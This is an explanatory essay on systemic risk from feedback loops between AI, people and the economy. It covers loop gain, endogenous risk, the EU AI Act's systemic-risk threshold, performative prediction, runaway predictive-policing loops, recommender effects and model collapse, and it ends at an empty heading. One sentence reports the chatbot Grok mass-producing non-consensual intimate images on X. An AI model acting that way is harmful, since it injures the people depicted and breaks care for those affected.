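# Systemic risks from feedback loops between AI systems, people and the economy

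## How feedback turns small effects into systemic risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems turn data about the world into text, predictions, decisions and actions. Once enough people rely on these outputs, they alter the world that the data describe. For example, when a lender rejects a group of applicants because of a model's predictions, those applicants never build up the repayment record that might have changed their next assessment. Similarly, web pages written by models end up in the training data of later models. A chain of effects that returns to its start is called a feedback loop. Most feedback loops do little harm, but some could add to systemic risk, the risk that all or a large part of a system stops working because of how its parts are connected.

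A system here is more than a collection of parts. Zigrand (2014), in *Systems and Systemic Risk in Finance and Economics*, contrasts an assortment of buses and trains with a public transport system. The transport system has a purpose, its parts depend on one another, and it remains the same system when individual buses are replaced. Unlike the assortment, it can also break down. Zigrand's definition of systemic risk is broader than the one above because it includes risk that a system creates while still working properly.

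### Loops, delay and gain

A reinforcing loop enlarges the change that started it. Shoppers who see a half-empty shelf buy extra, which empties the shelf further and alarms the next shoppers. A balancing loop shrinks the original change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a room that is too warm. Delay can make a balancing loop overshoot. Someone in a cold shower turns the tap, feels no change for several seconds, turns it further, gets scalded, and overcorrects the other way. Many safeguards around AI are slow balancing loops, including editors who correct errors, workers who retrain, and regulators who step in.

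How far a loop carries a disturbance depends on its loop gain: the size of a change after one trip around the loop, divided by its size before. Take a shock of size 1 and a gain of *g*. The first trip adds *g*, the next adds *g*², and so on. As long as *g* lies between 0 and 1, the additions shrink and the total settles at a finite figure:

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

With a gain of 0.5, a shock of 1 grows to a total of 2. With a gain of 0.9, it grows to 10. Both loops are reinforcing, but the growth levels off by itself. With a gain of 1.1, the total grows without limit. After ten trips around the loop, the latest addition is about 2.6 times the original shock, the running total is about 18.5 times the original shock, and both are still rising. A balancing loop has a negative gain, which reduces the shock. A gain of −0.5 leaves 1/1.5, or about two thirds, of it.

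The total is very sensitive to the gain when the gain is near 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. A researcher who measures a gain of 0.95, give or take 0.1, therefore cannot tell a large but finite effect from a runaway one. The gain also changes over time. Panic buying, for example, ends when cupboards are full or the shop runs out. The time each trip around the loop takes matters as well, because ten trips take seconds in an electronic market and perhaps a decade in the training of successive models.

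Much writing on AI risk identifies feedback loops without estimating how strong they are. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) treats harmful feedback loops as a class of AI risk, with the race to build AI as an example. A company that fears falling behind releases its systems sooner and tests them less, governments with the same fear invest, and rivals respond by speeding up. Kilian draws such chains as a diagram with a plus or minus sign on each arrow. The signs show whether a loop would reinforce itself but not how strongly, so a loop with a gain of 0.2 looks the same as one with a gain of 1.2.

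The outcome may also depend on whether a balancing loop operates at the same time. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe two versions of a process in which developers train large language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) on web pages containing earlier models' mistakes. The quality of the web can hold steady if people correct the mistakes first, but errors may accumulate if software collects the pages unchecked. The example is illustrative and isn't based on measurements.

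### Risk that participants create themselves

London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000, and within moments it was swaying so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails. It was then shut for more than 18 months. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, use the episode to explain the kind of risk they think does the most damage in finance. Each walker pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, a tenth of the vertical force, and in a crowd walking at random these small pushes should cancel out. The chance that a thousand people fall into step by accident is close to zero. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone on it adjusts their balance at the same moment. This pushes the bridge further, people adjust again, and the swaying continues long after the gust has passed. Danielsson and Shin argue that, with enough people on the bridge, the chance that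 everyone ends up in step is close to one.

The bridge also had something like a tipping point, the level at which a small further change moves a system to a different lasting state. In tests by the engineering firm Arup, the movement grew only slightly with each extra walker up to 156, but grew sharply when ten more people joined. An engineer extrapolating from the first 150 walkers would not have predicted this. Each extra walker may have raised the gain a little until it passed 1 at around 156 walkers.

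Danielsson and Shin use the term "endogenous risk" for risk from shocks that a system itself generates and amplifies. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system, as a storm does. Endogenous risk arises when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Roulette has no endogenous risk, because gamblers' bets don't affect the spin. In poker, the outcome depends on what the other players do, and Danielsson and Shin complain that banks managed risks like those in poker with methods suited to roulette.

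Danielsson and Shin take their main cases from financial markets. Before the crash of October 1987, investors with about $100 billion, or about 3 per cent of the US stock market, followed "portfolio insurance", a set of rules that required selling shares as prices fell. Between 14 and 16 October the market dropped by about 10 per cent. Under the rules, investors should have sold roughly $12 billion of shares in response, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so a large backlog of sales remained when the market opened on Monday the 19th. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and its many imitators held similar positions with borrowed money. When they made losses, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold assets to raise it, which lowered prices and increased everyone's losses. Danielsson and Shin note that a moderate fall is unlikely in such a market, because prices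 either hold or drop a long way.

These are reconstructions after the event, and they do not quantify the gain in either year. Danielsson and Shin also limit their claim, as they consider the roulette view perfectly adequate when traders hold varied opinions and positions. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) later presented a more exact model of the idea. The risk that traders perceive determines how they act, their actions determine the actual risk, and the market is in equilibrium when perceived and actual risk match.

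### Loops, common causes and cascades

Writers on systemic risk often confuse three mechanisms that need different remedies. The first is a feedback loop that amplifies change. Shoppers who see a shelf emptying buy extra, which empties it faster, and a limit of one pack per customer weakens the loop. The second is a common cause, such as a heavy snowfall that keeps half an office at home. Nobody's absence leads to anyone else's, and the firm would do better with staff who live in different places. The third is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. A late train occupies its platform, holds up the train behind and makes passengers miss their connections. These delays don't make the first train any later, and slack in the timetable would contain them.

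The 1987 stock market crash combined a common cause, a loop and a cascade. Many investors followed the same selling rule (the common cause), their sales lowered the prices that triggered further sales (the loop), and when the stock market seized up, traders turned to index futures, which then sold at steep discounts (the cascade). Definitions of systemic risk can also blur the differences between these mechanisms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) collects several. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz describes losses passing along a chain of institutions, which is a cascade, while George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott include the breakdown of an entire system by any route. The distinction matters for AI because when many lenders share one model, a situation known as monoculture, a fault in that model can harm thousands of people at once without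 any loop.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed that people often fail to interrupt these processes because the systems are complex and tightly coupled. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from the US health-research agency, describes a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. In a tightly coupled system, a process leaves little room to pause once it is under way. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will almost inevitably have a major accident over time, whatever safety measures the operators add, so he called such accidents "normal."

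An encyclopedia.com entry, *Normal Accidents*, describes the accident at Lake Peigneur, which lay close to both an oil rig and a mine. The people running each operation understood little of how the lake, the rig and the mine were connected. After the accident, the canal linking the lake to the Gulf of Mexico reversed its flow, a gas well ruptured and caught fire, and the lake drained in seven hours, though nobody died. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on aviation, points out that complexity and tight coupling do not produce accidents alone, since something has to go wrong first. Complexity and tight coupling then disable the balancing loop that human operators normally supply, because the operators cannot see what is happening or cannot act before it has spread.

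### Two ways to define systemic risk from AI

Hacker and colleagues apply this older thinking to AI and sort the risks into four kinds, according to where the model sits:

- Single-model risk comes from one widely adopted model or platform, whose bias or failure appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- Multi-model risk comes from separate models that fail together, because they share training data or design, or because they interact. Herding in a stressed financial market is one example. Parallel failures among AI agents, systems that take actions in software or markets with little human direction at each step, are another.
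- Model-platform risk arises when AI becomes part of a large online service. Hacker and colleagues cite recommendation systems that favour whatever holds attention, and the mass production of non-consensual intimate images by the chatbot Grok on the social network X.
- Model-institution risk arises inside government, finance or law enforcement, as when predictive policing carries past bias into decisions about where to send officers.

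The four kinds help show where to look, but are much less useful for predicting whether an effect will grow. The Grok case involved production and spread on a huge scale but no obvious loop. Predictive policing becomes a loop only if the arrests that follow are used to make the next forecast.

Hacker and colleagues use four criteria to decide whether a risk is systemic: its scale, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. This is a generous test, and all three of the disputed cases they apply it to pass: large-scale discrimination, false statements by language models, and environmental damage. But they exclude isolated errors, even grave ones, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to child murder.

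The European Union's AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It defines systemic risk separately, in a passage quoted by Hacker and colleagues, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and can change the threshold.

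There is a good case for this approach. The Act's explanatory preamble justifies it on the ground that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" (Recital 111). That is plausible for some dangers. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on what it can do, and a single user may be enough. Computing power is also easy to measure early. According to Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers allocate it before training begins, so they can notify the authorities in good time. Hacker and colleagues accept that a clear threshold can spare small firms and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of trouble, but they object that the Act makes this regulatory choice part of the definition of systemic risk.

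The argument for a definition based on interaction is that a loop's gain depends on how many people use a system, how alike their reactions are and how quickly those reactions return as new inputs. Training compute measures none of these. A small model embedded in critical infrastructure could matter more than a huge one that few people use. Hacker and colleagues also point out that a model can lose its systemic status merely because stronger ones appear, even though its users and risks stay the same. Under the reading of the Act that they think prevails, a risk counts only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models, which would exclude a loop that ran equally well through older, cheaper ones.

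The two definitions differ less in practice. Recital 110 of the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets a threshold by reach, placing duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a regulator can count users only after release and can know the computing power beforehand, so the AI Act's threshold is easier to enforce, even though the interaction-based definition is a better guide to feedback. A law could use the interaction-based definition to define the risk and the computing threshold to decide which companies have duties.

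Eight possible feedback loops connect AI systems with people and the economy. The evidence on whether each loop closes, and how strong the feedback is, varies a great deal.

| Loop | What goes in | What changes | What returns to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A forecast about people or events | Decisions based on the forecast | Outcomes that the forecast helped to bring about |
| Training | Text and images from earlier models | The variety and accuracy of new models | More model output for later training |
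| Similarity | Suggestions from similar models | The range of what people write and think | More uniform material for models and readers |
| Shared decisions | Scores from the same or related models | Who gets jobs, loans or services | Records that reflect the earlier decisions |
| Skill | Work handed to AI | People's practice and shared knowledge | A greater need to rely on AI |
| Demand | Replacement of workers with AI | Wages and consumer spending | Pressure on firms to cut costs again |
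| Finance | A price fall or an alarm about a bank | Sales and withdrawals by AI agents | Lower prices and greater alarm |
| Infrastructure | A failure in a shared service | The load on connected services and agents | Further failures and repeated requests |

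## Predictions that change what they predict

The simplest loop between AI and the world has four steps. A model makes a prediction, someone acts on it, the action changes the data, and a developer retrains the model on the changed data. For example, a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model predicts default. The higher rate makes default more likely, and a default becomes training data for the next model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction*, and call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. Related loops occur when models are trained on model-written text and when chatbots echo their users' beliefs, but the mechanism is easiest to follow when the prediction is a single number.

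Suppose that 10 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default at its ordinary interest rate. The bank raises its rates when it expects more defaults, and each percentage point of predicted default adds *e* points of actual default. Every year the bank takes last year's default rate as its new prediction:

next prediction = 10 + *e* × current prediction

The multiplier *e* is the loop gain. If *e* is 0.5 and the bank starts by predicting 10 per cent, its next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they eventually settle at 20. A bank that starts at 40 also settles at 20. If *e* is 1.1, predictions that start at 10 rise to 21, 33.1 and 46.4 and keep growing. They would pass 100 per cent at the seventh retraining, so in reality something would have to stop them, such as the bank ceasing to lend.

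The case where the prediction settles at 20 per cent is also worrying. The model looks perfect because 20 per cent of borrowers do default. But half of those defaults happen only because of the bank's pricing, and no test of the model's accuracy would reveal this.

### Stable models and good models

Perdomo and colleagues extend this reasoning to models with many adjustable settings. Write θ for the settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on the model's predictions, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. The retraining rule is then:

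θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where the data Z come from D(θₜ)

Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is optimal if its loss on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that other model would produce.

Stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose a coin's chance of heads depends on the forecast. The forecast chance is 0.5 + θ and the actual chance is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the lowest loss is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75 per cent and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, but the coin lands heads only 77 per cent of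 the time. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads, yet its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes heads more likely and the result therefore more predictable. A forecast that is optimal in this sense is good for the forecaster but need not be good for the people whose behaviour it steers.

The central theorem gives a condition under which retraining always converges on a single stable model:

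ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is a ceiling on the size of the loop gain. If the ceiling is below 1, the loop settles. If it is 1 or more, the loop may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does.

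Forecasts can also fail to converge by oscillating, without growing endlessly. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so with repeated retraining the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could cause a similar oscillation if it sent all drivers away from the road where it expected a jam.

Retraining in smaller steps can correct overshooting, but it only slows an error that keeps growing in the same direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version of retraining that limits the jump from one model to the next. In the one-number case with a gain of −1.1, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but moving only halfway to the new fit cuts the error to a twentieth in a single round. With a gain of +1.1, moving halfway still leaves the error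 growing by 5 per cent a round.

Later theory has made stability easier to reach, but not more desirable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute, and proves that a mixture of models can be stable however the data respond. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) had already warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. The gap is small when the data respond weakly to the model, but the strength of that response has to be measured, because the theorems don't establish it. In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used real data on borrowers but had to assume how the borrowers would react.

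### Patrols and the crimes they record

The bank's prediction changes what happens to borrowers, but some predictions change only what gets recorded. Suppose two districts, East and West, have equal crime, but East has 11 past incidents on record and West has 10. The police send every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and they record only the crimes that patrols find. If patrols find five crimes a week, the records stand at 16 to 10 after one week and 61 to 10 after ten. More data cannot correct the mistaken prediction that East has more crime, because all of it comes from East.

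*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a less extreme rule, in which a district's chance of a patrol equals its share of past records. It models the rule as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to that district, and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. If the districts have equal crime, the share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck, so the police would never learn that the districts are the same. If East started with 11 balls and the other district with 10, East's final share would fall between roughly 35 and 70 per cent nine times in ten.

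When crime rates differ, even slightly, the district with more crime can end up with all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove this for two districts where a visit finds crime 10 per cent and 11 per cent of the time. But the proof describes the limit after unlimited time, and the drift in this example is very slow. From an even split, the quieter district's records would have to grow, on average, to about 3.5 billion times their initial number before the busier one drew 90 per cent of patrols. The loop matters more when the gap is wider. In simulations with drug-crime estimates for Oakland, where old records also gradually expired, every patrol ended up in the busiest district within 1,000 days. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have given that district 57 per cent of them and the second-busiest the rest.

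Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that such reports do not remove the error entirely. They can still remove most of it. When reports make up half the weight of the data, the formula in the paper gives the busiest Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 57. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. In simulations, however, PredPol, a commercial policing program, remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

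The proposed correction discards records in proportion to patrols. If East gets 90 per cent of patrols, the police drop 90 per cent of the incidents officers discover there, but only 10 per cent of those officers discover in West. With equal crime, the two districts then add records at the same rate. The method works on the data going into a program, so a police force could use it without access to the program's code.

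The correction works only if each district gets at least some patrols, since reweighting cannot recover crimes from a place where nobody looked. Officers must also find crime at a rate that tracks the true rate. If they stop more people per visit in East, the correction will preserve that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime records are skewed by area and type of crime, and say their solution may fail in that case.

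### People who learn a model's bias

A model can also alter the judgement of the people who use it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this effect with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays.

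Another 50 people then did the task with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Once they were working with it, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had learned the bias rather than just copied an answer.

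When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. A middle group that studied the original answers chose "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, and the final group's rate went from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent, a difference well within chance. Participants' beliefs about their partner explained part of the contrast. Those who worked with the network but thought it was a person reached 55.3 per cent in the last block.

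The network enlarged the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When it is hard to tell which arrays are sad, leaning towards the more common answer improves a model's score. Glickman and Sharot tested this by adding a 3-point bias to perfectly accurate labels, and the network reproduced it. When they added the same bias to random labels, the network classified every array as sad. Cleaner training data would therefore weaken this loop considerably.

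From the first group of people to the last, the average bias roughly doubled, from 3.1 points above an even split to 6.3. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the last group's answers, so the experiment covers only one pass around the loop. It gives little evidence about whether the bias would double again on the next pass, as a loop gain of 2 would imply. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasts. People also have some capacity to correct themselves. Without any outside help, the original group's "more sad" answers fell from 56.7 per cent in the first block to 51.9 per cent in later ones.

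Working with an AI system can make people's judgements more accurate as well as less accurate. When 120 people estimated the direction of moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A more lifelike test used the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men 85 per cent of the time. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2 per cent of trials, up from 32.4 per cent. A control group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

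### Recommendations and tastes

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products that each user sees. Users' choices become training data, and the retrained system selects what to offer them next. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates this loop with periodic retraining. In the simulations, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time for every recommender and dataset. Wider adoption of the recommender mainly changed the level of variety, not its long-term direction.

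Simulations can follow the loop for years, but their authors have to assume how people respond. Field experiments show how people actually respond, but usually for a short time and within limits the platforms set. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes this trade-off and reports that the field evidence on variety often conflicts.

The evidence on political attitudes is mixed as well. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants used a site that resembled YouTube and chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people got two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others got three from the side they had just watched and one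 from the other. Compared with the balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the liberal share of chosen videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives.

Attitudes barely changed. Most differences were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment showed people increasingly extreme videos and found no effect from the increase. The null results are informative because the first three studies were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They count against the idea that a session of slanted videos radicalises most viewers, but they cannot exclude a small effect that builds up over years, which is how a feedback loop would be expected to operate.

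A longer experiment on X did find a shift. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a more conservative direction. Earlier research on Meta's platforms had found no political effect, but it had tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off. The difference may matter because the algorithm changes which voices regularly reach a user, and turning it off does not necessarily undo that change (Digital Content Next, *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds*, 2026). The result applies to one platform in one period, and the experiment did not establish how far the changed opinions then altered the algorithm, which is the other half of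 the feedback loop.

The best evidence for that return path comes from a randomised experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform in 2022, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* using a sample of 200,000 users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. During the week of the sleep campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

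Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos. It rarely offered them, so it collected little evidence of its mistake, much as the police collected none from West. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the updated system offered more celebrity content. It became better at predicting what people would watch in the middle of the night, which worked against the campaign.

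Random assignment gives good reason to believe that the campaign raised use. The explanation for the increase is less certain because it rests on later changes in the feeds and on differences between users. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18.5 per cent of the treated group received a reminder and the boost stopped after one showing. The study is a preprint about a single campaign, and its result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

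### When the loop corrects itself

A loop that stops growing can still settle at a wrong value, as the bank's did at 20 per cent. Correcting it takes information that the model's own decisions have not shaped. When a decision affects only what gets recorded, observing outcomes independently of that decision provides this information. Police can survey residents about crime in every district. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay. A recommender can occasionally show videos that it ranks low, as happened by accident during the sleep campaign.

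Some predictions prompt actions that prevent the predicted event, so even complete records can mislead. If police respond to a forecast of burglaries with patrols that deter the burglars, the forecast looks like a false alarm. If they then retrain the model on data from those quiet weeks and withdraw the patrols, the burglars may return. This is a balancing loop, but its delay can make patrols and burglaries alternate, much like the forecast that flips between 0 and 1.

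Developers can look for such patterns before they release a system. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a research overview, describes FairSense, a tool that simulates many possible futures and identifies the few factors that most affect the outcome. Developers can then monitor those factors, though the simulations are only as accurate as the assumed responses.

The bank has complete and correct records of what happens to every borrower, but it doesn't know how many of the same people would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. To find out, it would have to offer that rate to a random sample, whatever the model predicted for them. It would then see 10 per cent default instead of 20.

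## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Text from earlier language models looks much like text from people, so developers who train new models on web pages have difficulty separating the two. If they can't, each new model is partly a copy of older ones, including their mistakes. Repeatedly training models on model output can lead to model collapse, the loss of rare cases, variety and accuracy.

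### Why repeated copying loses variety

The effect appears even with a bell curve. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people, fits a normal distribution to them and throws the measurements away. She then draws 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The heights in any sample lie a little closer to the sample's own average than to the true average, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance (the average squared distance from the sample's mean) tends to come out slightly too low. With *n* heights in each round and a starting variance of σ², the expected variance after *t* rounds is:

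σ² × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵗ

With 100 heights, each round keeps 99 per cent of the variance on average, so about 37 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. With 10,000 heights, about 99 per cent would remain after the same number of rounds.

Most runs do worse than this average, because a few runs in which the variance stays high pull it up to 37 per cent. Half of all runs end with less than about 13 per cent. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias in the estimate, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run because random changes multiply. For example, a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually falls to zero even with the corrected estimate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on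 Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters, since developers train one chain of models and can't afford to train many and average the results.

Rare cases disappear first because a sample can miss them entirely. If a model learns the word frequencies in a 1,000-word text exactly and generates 1,000 new words at random, a word that appeared once in the original has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A word missing from the new text has a frequency of zero in the next model, so it can't reappear in later rounds.

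*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long a word survives when each model is trained on the previous model's output. A word that appears once in the original text has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds, while a word that appears ten times has about an 82 per cent chance. The time to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. A larger body of text therefore protects common words and overall variance very well, but it doesn't help a word that appears only once, which has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first round whether the text has a thousand words or a trillion. Real language models generalise between contexts instead of just counting words, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how quickly real models would lose words.

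### Collapse in language models

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a dataset of the same size, which was used to train the next model, and so on. They ran one version in which later models were trained only on generated text, and another in which every round also included a random 10 per cent of the original text.

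Both versions got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but the loss was minor when 10 per cent of the original data remained. In one example from a degraded chain, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Beam search may have contributed to the decline, because it looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out much of the unusual text a model could produce. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) warns that settings which reduce randomness remove rare cases from the next training set.

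Some very fast collapses have a more mundane cause, which is reused random numbers. Language models choose each word partly at random, and researchers often fix a "seed", a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a program for running language models, gave every passage in a batch the same random draws when given one seed for the batch. Reusing the seed repeated those draws in the next generation. Words chosen by luck became more likely through training, and then the same draws favoured them again, so they were chosen even more often. Because the passages shared the same draws, they all pushed the model in the same direction.

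With the reused seed, the share of unique four-word sequences in one model's output fell from 98 to 15 per cent within three generations. Changing the seed each generation kept it at 95 per cent. Liu and Han also found signs of the problem in the released data of a peer-reviewed collapse experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model, so some published rates of collapse may be due more to software settings than to the loop itself. Even when every passage had its own seed, five of the eight models they tested still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent.

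### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues discarded at least 90 per cent of the original text in each round, but training a model doesn't remove existing text from the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when new data are added to the old. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Prediction error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment measures drift from a starting dataset rather than from human writing.

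Accumulation worked less well for images. Error on pictures of faces still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

The mathematics is easiest to follow for a model that estimates a single number, such as average height. Call the estimate after *t* rounds Yₜ. Each new synthetic batch has an average of Yₜ₋₁, the previous estimate, plus some sampling noise Uₜ. A developer who keeps only the newest batch gets Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ, so the noise piles up at full strength. A developer who keeps every batch already has *t* − 1 of them with an average of Yₜ₋₁, and adding the new one gives:

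Yₜ = [(*t* − 1)Yₜ₋₁ + (Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ)] / *t* = Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ/*t*

The new noise now counts only 1/*t* as much. Squaring it means that round *t* adds 1/*t*² to the expected squared error, if the first model's error is 1. The total can therefore never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. They also consider a developer who throws away the old data but generates a larger batch each round. Round *t* then adds 1/*t* to the error, so the total error grows slowly but without limit.

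| Rounds | Squared error, newest batch only | Squared error, newest batch only but growing | Squared error, all batches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulating data stops the error from growing without limit, but the extra data doesn't improve the model. After 1,000 rounds, the model has 1,000 times as much training data as the first model, but its squared error is 64 per cent higher. If people had supplied all the new data, the squared error would have fallen to a thousandth of the first model's.

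*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies training on mixtures of human and synthetic data. When no more than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, as it does with human data alone, so a tenfold cut in error takes about ten times as many rounds. Above half, the error falls much more slowly. The same cut takes about 100 times as many rounds with 75 per cent synthetic data, and about 100,000 times as many with 90 per cent.

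Whether synthetic data makes up more than half of the training set matters even more when a model sorts things into categories. Suppose an email filter wrongly marks certain messages as spam and supplies more than half of the new labels for such messages. A new filter that follows the majority of labels will copy the mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that standard training can stall in this way once the synthetic share passes half. They also construct methods that keep improving the model at any synthetic share, given unlimited computation.

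All of these results assume that the truth stays fixed. An archive of human text from before ChatGPT can help keep a model accurate about medieval churches, but it contains nothing about a new disease or law. Developers need new human text to cover those, and the decline of public question-and-answer sites reduces one source of it.

### Eight meanings of collapse

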